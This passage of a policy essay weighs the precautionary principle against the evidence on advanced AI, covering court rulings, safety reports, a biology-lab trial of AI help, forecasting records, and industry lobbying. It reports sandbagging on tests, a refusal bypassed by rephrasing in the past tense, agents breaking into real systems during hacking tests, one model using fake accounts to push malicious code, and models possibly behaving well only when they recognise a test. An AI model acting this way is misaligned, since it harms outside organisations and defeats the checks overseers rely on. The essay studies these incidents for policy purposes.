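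Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit within a week, and 24 states followed in March. According to Harvard EELP, states and campaign groups also complained to EPA that it had done some of its technical analysis after public comment closed. In July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case while EPA redid the analysis behind its claim that regulation would be futile. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their motion and accuses them of stalling. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, suggests they want to keep the case open until a new president can reverse the repeal in 2029. He also reports that the court has postponed the main arguments until it has dealt with such motions. According to Johansson (2026), in *GHG Standards Repeal*, the court had not issued a final decision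 as of December 8, 2026. A separate challenge to EPA's repeal, published in September, of most of its carbon limits for power plants was also pending.

### Labels and standards of proof

A legal system's label as precautionary or risk-based does not determine how its courts rule on precautionary measures. The decided cases do not show a pattern of such measures usually surviving in Europe and failing in the United States.

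| Case | What the government had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaded gasoline, US, 1976** | A significant risk, which it could infer from incomplete data | Limit upheld |
| **Benzene, US, 1980** | That a significant risk was more likely than not | Limit struck down |
| **Hormones, WTO, 1998** | A risk assessment specific to residues in meat | Ban found illegal |
| **Antibiotics, EU, 2002** | A scientifically supported risk, not full proof | Ban upheld |
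| **Modified crops, WTO, 2006** | Timely decisions, and a risk assessment for national bans | Delays and bans found illegal |
| **Sandeels, EU–UK, 2025** | The best available advice, and a proper weighing of costs | Science accepted; English decision partly faulted |

The US government won one case and lost the other within four years. The judges who upheld the EU's ban on antibiotics applied a rule against regulating hypothetical risks, which American industry lawyers could also have proposed. Officials generally won when they had assessed the particular danger and explained their reasons, and lost when they relied on a general presumption, as OSHA did over benzene and the EU did over hormones. This is consistent with the random sample of risks that Hammitt and his co-authors studied, in which neither the United States nor Europe was stricter on average.

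Six cases can't establish a general rule, particularly when lawyers remember them because the results were surprising or close. A standard of proof also leaves judges considerable discretion, as when nine judges applied the same standard to the same evidence on lead and split five to four.

There is less evidence on review duties, because courts seldom see what a review achieves. The antibiotics ban came with a date for reconsideration and a plan for monitoring resistance, and officials had better data when they extended it. OSHA had no comparable deadline after it lost the benzene case, and took seven years to issue a new limit.

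## What tests, incidents and forecasts show about advanced AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, changes every few months, so evidence about it can be out of date before officials read it. OSHA did not have this problem with benzene, which stayed the same during the seven years the agency took to replace its limit after losing in court. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pace of change in AI creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that do nothing or make matters worse, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts worked on the report, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, and it makes no policy recommendations.

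Acting early risks false positives, but even a government that is right about a danger can choose a rule that stops working. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than regulators expected.

### The gap between testing and use

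Waiting for more studies has option value only if they make it possible to distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones. Developers test their models before release, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in these tests and how they behave in use.

Part of the gap comes from tests that don't measure the right thing. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, without the skill the question is meant to test, so its score can overstate its ability. In experiments, models have also scored lower than they could have, which researchers call "sandbagging". Testers therefore can't correct for both errors by marking every score down.

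Even an accurate test score may not predict what happens with real users. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Testers also can't try every input, and some models that refused a harmful request complied when the user rephrased it in the past tense.

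The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reaches a similar view. It comes from a 40-member panel that the General Assembly established in 2025. The panel adds that models now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of tests, which then can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. On one test of advanced science questions, the best score rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two independent groups, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the earlier report.

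The United Nations panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests testing models on realistic tasks, inspecting how they work internally, and tracking what they do after release. It also says there is little evidence on whether existing governance measures work. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That was his own conclusion, since the panel's mandate doesn't include recommending policies. The panel's findings give governments a reason to act soon, but with little evidence on which measures work, governments also have a reason to choose ones they can check and reverse.

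### A trial in a biology laboratory

One of the most serious fears about AI is that it could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Models outscore experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much the models help novices in a real laboratory.

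Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on separate tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus.

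| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the three core tasks** | 27% | 12% |
| **Completed the three core tasks** | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| **Completed the cell culture task** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. But only nine people did, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that a trial like this would miss a doubling of the odds of success about 64 percent of the time, and a tripling 27 percent of the time.

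There were some signs that AI helped modestly. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not make the average novice many times more capable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

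The trial, which began in June 2025 and was published in February 2026, is even weaker evidence about later models. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would have grown between 5 and 20 times from the start of the trial to December 2026. Laboratory skill may improve much more slowly, since it depends partly on practice and demonstration. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. But the models made technical errors that better ones might avoid, and users may learn to ask better questions.

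Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A real attacker might have scientific training or a team. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They applied something close to the strong version of the precautionary principle to themselves. If a trial finds no effect but had a high chance of missing a real one, its result is not a good reason to remove those safeguards.

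### Agents that broke into real systems

In the biology trial, written tests had suggested more danger than the laboratory showed. The reverse happened in 2026 with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in four incidents during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

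The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case in which it had deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

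These incidents showed that capable agents can exceed their instructions and affect outsiders, which had previously been a prediction based on theory and laboratory experiments. They also showed that a company can easily overlook such behavior. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Until then, the lack of a report was not evidence that no incident had occurred. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

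Nobody yet knows how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate in that test could plausibly be between 11 and 35 percent. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. The first rate is almost 10,000 times the second, partly because they come from different tests that counted different things. Neither rate applies to public use, because the testers had asked the models to hack and had switched off safeguards that released models have.

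Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training improved the models or the models recognized that they were being tested. More good results in the same test can't settle this, because both explanations predict them. If a good result is 95 percent likely under either explanation, seeing one gives no reason to favor one over the other. Researchers would need to observe something the explanations predict differently, such as how the models behave in real use with no sign of a test.

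Anthropic's four incidents add a further complication, which is that a model can take more risks because it believes it is in a test, and this is dangerous whenever that belief is wrong. More realistic tests help expose models that are dangerous in use because they behave well only when they recognize a test, but they do not stop a model from treating a real company as part of an exercise.

### What an outside review found

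Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to training or safeguards. They considered Anthropic's case far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

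The reason for the low risk affects how long it will last. As a simplification, suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is inclined to cause one, is able to, and gets past the safeguards:

chance of catastrophe = chance it is inclined × chance it is able × chance the safeguards fail

If these chances are 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, the result is 0.05 percent. If the next model has a 40 percent chance of being able, instead of 1 percent, and the other chances stay the same, the result is 2 percent, or 40 times as high. The numbers are only illustrative, but such jumps are why a finding of low risk that depends on limited ability needs renewing with each new model. Anthropic's list of limitations in its own argument includes that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

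METR has repeatedly agreed more with Anthropic's conclusions than with its arguments for them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

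The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and didn't test the models themselves, so their judgment is an expert assessment of one company's argument. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' acceptance of the conclusion is still some evidence for it, because they found so much to criticize.

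### The forecasting record

If safety depends on limited capabilities, governments need to know how long the limits will last. The writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. It found that the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

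| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026** | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September |
| **Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026** | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| **Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026** | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
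| **AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem** | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| **Large effects on GDP and employment by now** | No (most forecasters) | No |

These misses are less independent than they look. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would continue, and that many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. If other forecasters did the same, one mistake affected many of their answers, and they may not repeat it. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, although he included several of his own failures.

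The last row of the table suggests that harm won't necessarily arrive earlier than expected, even though capabilities have. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests, but they were about right on the economy, and in the biology trial they expected AI to help novices much more than it did. A government can reasonably conclude that it has less time to prepare than it thought in 2025, but it can't use capability forecasts alone to estimate how much damage to expect.

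### Whether an AI catastrophe has a probability

Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to score. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such numbers have no sound basis and should not guide policy.

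They argue that a credible probability needs a basis. Insurers count past events, but AI has never caused an extinction. Engineers can calculate how often a machine will fail from a tested theory of its parts, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgment, which we trust in a weather forecaster because we can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather. If 100 separate worlds developed advanced AI, we could distinguish an extinction rate of 3 percent from one of 0.38 percent reasonably well. We can't make that comparison with only one world, and nobody would survive an extinction to check the forecast.

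A good record on other questions is only a partial guide to how well someone will forecast AI. Superforecasters had a strong record in geopolitics but still underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasting programs now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to other kinds.

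Those who use the estimates can reply that governments have to decide anyway. Allowing a technology without conditions makes sense only if the danger is small enough to accept, so a government that does this has made a judgment about probability even if it never states a number. It can also work backwards and ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose a measure would prevent one-tenth of the danger, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The measure is worthwhile if

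probability of catastrophe > cost of the measure / (0.1 × $100 trillion)

A measure that costs $10 billion passes at any probability above 0.1 percent. The median superforecaster and the median expert would both support it, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the measure costs $200 billion, the threshold rises to 2 percent, and only one of them would support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to the other inputs. Nobody has good evidence that a given measure would prevent a tenth of the danger, and someone who put the probability at 0.001 percent would reject both measures. The reply is strongest for cheap measures that would be useful even without a catastrophe, such as keeping incident records. Whether an expensive measure is worthwhile depends on guesses that nobody can check, so a 3 percent estimate can't justify a costly ban, and a 0.38 percent estimate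 can't show that a ban would be a mistake.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance in AI

AI's dangers fall under several headings in Stirling's grid, so it would be misleading to give a single answer about whether the evidence on AI is good enough.

| Danger | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors in a routine task, such as summarizing documents** | Risk | Users can count the errors and estimate what each one costs |
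| **Fraud and fake intimate images** | Risk, but only roughly measured | These harms are common and well documented, though data on their frequency and severity are poor |
| **Cyberattacks** | Uncertainty | Criminals already use AI, but it may help defenders as much as attackers |
| **Biological weapons** | Uncertainty | The harm is clear, but the best trial was small and tested older models |
| **Job losses** | Uncertainty | Economists disagree about the size of the effect, and early evidence differs between countries |
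| **Loss of human control over AI** | Uncertainty, close to ignorance | People can describe the outcome in outline, but have no frequencies and may not have thought of every way it could happen |
| **Large numbers of agents interacting** | Mostly ignorance | Researchers expect new kinds of failure but can name only a few |

Even well-measured effects of AI on jobs may leave uncertainty. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. Both results may be correct, because employers and labor laws differ between countries. If so, they don't provide a reliable forecast for a third country.

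The last row covers an area where surprises seem likely but the specific dangers are unknown. Monitoring and gradual introduction are more promising there than tests for particular dangers, as they were for fluorocarbons before 1974.

A danger can also move between these conditions in either direction. Break-ins by AI agents during tests were hypothetical until people observed them, and with enough records researchers may be able to estimate how often they happen. But an error rate that a hospital measured for one model may not hold for its replacement, which turns a risk back into an uncertainty. Researchers who study AI therefore have to keep checking which of their earlier findings are still true, so their evidence doesn't accumulate as steadily as the evidence on asbestos did.

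## Who supplies the evidence in AI policymaking

Much of the evidence on advanced AI comes from the companies that sell it. Most of the known break-ins by Anthropic's agents were found in the company's own records, and the outside experts who reviewed its risk report did not test the models themselves. Critics compare this to the decades when cigarette makers paid for research on smoking. But nobody has an archive of AI companies' files like the one for tobacco companies, so researchers study what outsiders can see: research funding, public comments on proposed rules, lobbying and campaign money.

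### Industry money in computer science

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare "Big Tech" with "Big Tobacco" in detail in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They argue that companies such as Google and Facebook began paying for research on the ethics of AI as public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s, much as tobacco companies promised to fund research in 1954. Such funding can improve a company's image, influence universities and the questions researchers choose, and help the company find sympathetic academics.

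To measure these ties, Abdalla and Abdalla listed all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies. They counted grants, awards, graduate school funding and any past job, including internships.

| | Grant or award | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| **Professors whose funding is known** | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
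| **All 267 professors, counting unknowns as having no tie** | 29% | 47% |
| **Professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding is known** | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The widely quoted figure of 84 percent excludes the almost 45 percent of professors whose websites gave too little information. It is probably too high, because a single line about a Google award can establish a tie, while ruling one out requires a full CV. The true share could be from 47 to 91 percent. There is also little sign that companies singled out ethics researchers for grants. Among professors working on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received one, or 58 percent, the same share as among ethics researchers.

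Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence honest researchers too, as studies in other fields have found. They do not claim that the companies meant to distort research, and they did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded professors. An internship long ago may have no effect on what someone publishes today. Their most direct evidence of steering comes from leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some topics.

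They also concede that the analogy is imperfect, since technology companies have done a lot of good and their harms are harder to identify than deaths from smoking. They chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes. That reaction may get readers to take conflicts of interest seriously, but it may also lead them to assume the worst. The lawyers who controlled much of the tobacco industry's research money refused to fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. To show that technology companies do the same, researchers would need to see the proposals those companies turned down.

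### Baum's warning about politicized skepticism

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum considered whether companies might use doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, as tobacco companies used doubt that smoking causes cancer. He distinguished skepticism meant to improve understanding from "politicized" skepticism, meant to serve other ends, such as avoiding regulation. At the time he found only hints of the politicized kind.

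Baum thought a campaign of this kind could work even better than the earlier ones. Many of the people who understand the technology best work for the companies that regulation would affect. Many other computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, so a company would not have to recruit skeptics. Some AI companies also run the platforms where people get their news. The question of whether superintelligence is dangerous might stay open indefinitely, because nobody can safely build one to find out. Baum also suggested that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible.

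Since then, some people in the industry have questioned the danger and others have stressed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that discussion of AI's added risks was still based on "research questions and hypotheticals". His firm's founders later helped pay for a campaign against strict regulation. This resembles what Baum described, but Casado may well be sincere. An investor who thinks the danger is imaginary has good reason to invest in AI and to oppose the rules. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes reports on how its own models might cause a catastrophe.

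Doubt about the science also seems less central to the AI industry's case than it was to the tobacco industry's. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. The most common justifications they found were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). A company can make either argument without denying that its product is dangerous. AI companies can also point to large benefits, which cigarette makers could not.

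The study is a rough guide at best. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around major AI events. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles strongly affects the result. Two people labeled each article separately. They chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100 articles and shared no labels for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

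### What commenters send to federal agencies

American agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing it. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which well-funded companies gain control by sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in comments on AI policy. They worked in five steps:

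1. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and selected 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket is the file on a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 concerned AI and had led to a published government response.
2. They collected 13,698 comments and discarded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals. They also removed near-copies from letter-writing campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664.
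3. They used a language model to extract each citation and the sentence it supported. When they checked it against 101 documents they had marked by hand, about 80 percent of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81 and 90 percent of those it should have, depending on the type.
4. They sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules, academic databases and a second language model. They classified the sources the model was unsure about by hand.
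5. They sorted the commenters by type of organization and compared comments of equal length.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source cited in a business comment. An asterisk marks a difference from business that could easily be due to chance.

| | All sources | Research | Government documents | Law |
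|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| **Civil society groups** | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| **Government bodies** | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| **Trade associations** | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| **Individuals** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited much more research than businesses did. According to the paper's abstract, all three also cited significantly more legal sources, but the detailed results show this only for civil society. Trade associations cited the most law. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Counting those associations as part of industry would narrow the gap between industry and the other groups.

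The researchers found no reliable difference between companies and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected companies to do so more, as food companies have in public health consultations. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations; 13 of them were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities.

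### Why the comments give little support for capture

Tran and colleagues reason that if companies were capturing agencies through their comments, those comments should contain more technical evidence than other commenters' do. Companies' comments contain less, so the study gives little support to the idea that companies capture agencies through comments alone.

That conclusion is reasonable, but this method could miss some kinds of capture. Information capture is supposed to work through volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes that effect. Businesses filed 709 comments, more than any other group. The business category also covers every sort of company, so the few that build frontier AI might behave quite differently from the rest. Those developers publish many of their safety tests on their own websites, so important technical evidence may be classed as a website, along with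 news stories.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether the citations had any effect, partly because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. They cite Alexander Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules and found that agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen a regulator's options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. Citation counts can't show which role a group plays, because a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all favor the same policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies each comment supported.

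Tobacco companies have cited little research in some policy consultations and a great deal in others. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, found that commenters who opposed regulating flavored e-cigarettes relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer-reviewed or came from people with a conflict of interest. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* reports that in a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes, industry submissions cited an average of 2.1 peer-reviewed sources, while those from health organizations cited 9.6. But when Britain proposed plain cigarette packs, four tobacco companies submitted 1,521 pages citing 143 pieces of research, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*. *‘It will harm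 business and increase illicit trade’* assessed 74 pieces of evidence from those submissions and found that the industry had financial ties to 35 of them, none of which was peer-reviewed.

A company's citation count is a poor guide to its motives. It is more useful to ask who paid for the evidence and whether anyone independent checked it. Hemmerich and her co-authors sorted comments by the position they took, while Tran and colleagues sorted them by who wrote them. The difference matters for AI because AI companies disagree about regulation.

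### Lobbying and campaign money

Comments are the most public way to influence an agency. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 information management. Much of what they described happens outside the comment process, though these are informed opinions rather than measurements.

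Spending on lobbying is easier to measure. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record (Bloomberg Government, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*). In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). A company's total covers all its business in Washington, so it overstates what the company spends on AI safety rules.

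Federal disclosures also list the topics companies lobby on. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. But companies don't have to disclose what their lobbyists said. A company could call for more research in a public comment and tell a senator in private that the danger is imaginary, and outsiders could not compare the two.

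AI companies and their leaders also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts their gifts to industry-affiliated political groups at more than $180 million. Some of these groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two opposing networks:

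- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports.

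The networks' largest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future, which wanted lighter rules, spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First, which wanted stricter rules, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

This split is an important difference from the tobacco industry, where the main companies had agreed not to compete over safety. AI companies that fund opposite sides are less likely to maintain a common story, since each has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. They could still cooperate where their interests align, for instance by keeping their test results private.

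### Who gains from stressing danger

A company that warns about its own product may profit from the warning. Buyers may take it as a sign that the product is powerful, and any resulting regulation may burden smaller rivals more. An annual compliance cost of $10 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rules passed out of fear of AI tend over time to serve concentrated industry groups, because those groups have more resources than the public and more at stake in each rule. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, whom Tran and colleagues cite, argue that technical claims about AI safety can also steer governments toward voluntary standards that suit the companies.

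The charge that a company wants regulation in order to burden its rivals is more plausible for some rules than for others. Requiring every AI developer to have a license would hurt small companies most, so a large developer that asks for this deserves suspicion. A rule that covers only the most capable models would mainly burden the company requesting it and competitors of a similar size.

Groups that warn about AI also have interests, since they could lose donations and influence if the danger proved small. One large funder of AI safety research, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has received most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Companies sometimes fund criticism of their rivals. Google once questioned a watchdog group's work because Oracle, another technology company, had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla point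 out that by objecting on these grounds, Google accepted their argument that funding affects research.

Readers can allow for such interests only if they know about them. Casper and colleagues, who favor more regulation, found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list company positions held by five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article was later updated with a notice that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the notice did not name them.

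With tobacco, a regulator could assume that industry money pushed research toward finding less harm. With AI, the likely direction of bias depends on who funds the research. A safety-minded developer may exaggerate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of its own models.

### Test results that companies keep

Companies can also leave the public uncertain by saying nothing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the decisions behind it. Only Microsoft was in a position to investigate why the assistant had made the threats. Before about 2020, developers generally published the code and methods behind their best models, so outsiders could examine them.

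Selective publication can deprive outsiders of evidence even if every published result is true. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and companies test half of the 100. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models it is used on and never flags a safe one. The companies publish all the reassuring results but only half of the alarming ones.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
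| **Not tested** | 10 | 40 |
| **Tested, reassuring result published** | 2 | 40 |
| **Tested, alarming result published** | 4 | 0 |
| **Tested, alarming result withheld** | 4 | 0 |

Outsiders hear nothing about 54 of the models, of which 14, or 26 percent, are dangerous. That is only slightly above the 20 percent they would have assumed without any reports, so they learn very little from the silence. The companies, however, know that four of those models are dangerous. If companies had to state which models they had tested, even without giving the results, outsiders could identify these four as the tested models with no published results.

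Outside researchers may not be able to remove this kind of uncertainty, because they often can't study a company's systems without its permission, but the company could remove it by sending a file. Some companies disclose bad news, as Anthropic did about its agents' break-ins, but while disclosure is voluntary, nobody outside can tell how much remains unpublished. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since the details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker and a competitor could copy their methods. These reasons justify showing some results only to regulators, but not hiding that a test took place.

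## How uncertainty is argued over in AI law and policy

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI disasters of a kind that had never happened. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

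Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that any California law on AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". These statements are compatible if evidence can come from sources other than a catastrophe, but he didn't specify in the message what evidence would have been enough. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

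Newsom's most specific objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would have applied strict rules to a large model doing simple tasks and none to a small model that might be just as dangerous. This objection was about whether the rule would work and had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Much of the argument since 2024 has treated these two questions as one, but better safety tests could show that a danger exists without showing that a given law would reduce it. Newsom's warning that small models "may emerge" as equally dangerous was also a prediction about harm that nobody had yet observed.

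### The case for a high standard of proof

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short case for waiting. They argued that the evidence for any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard, because a law passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They recommended measuring *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

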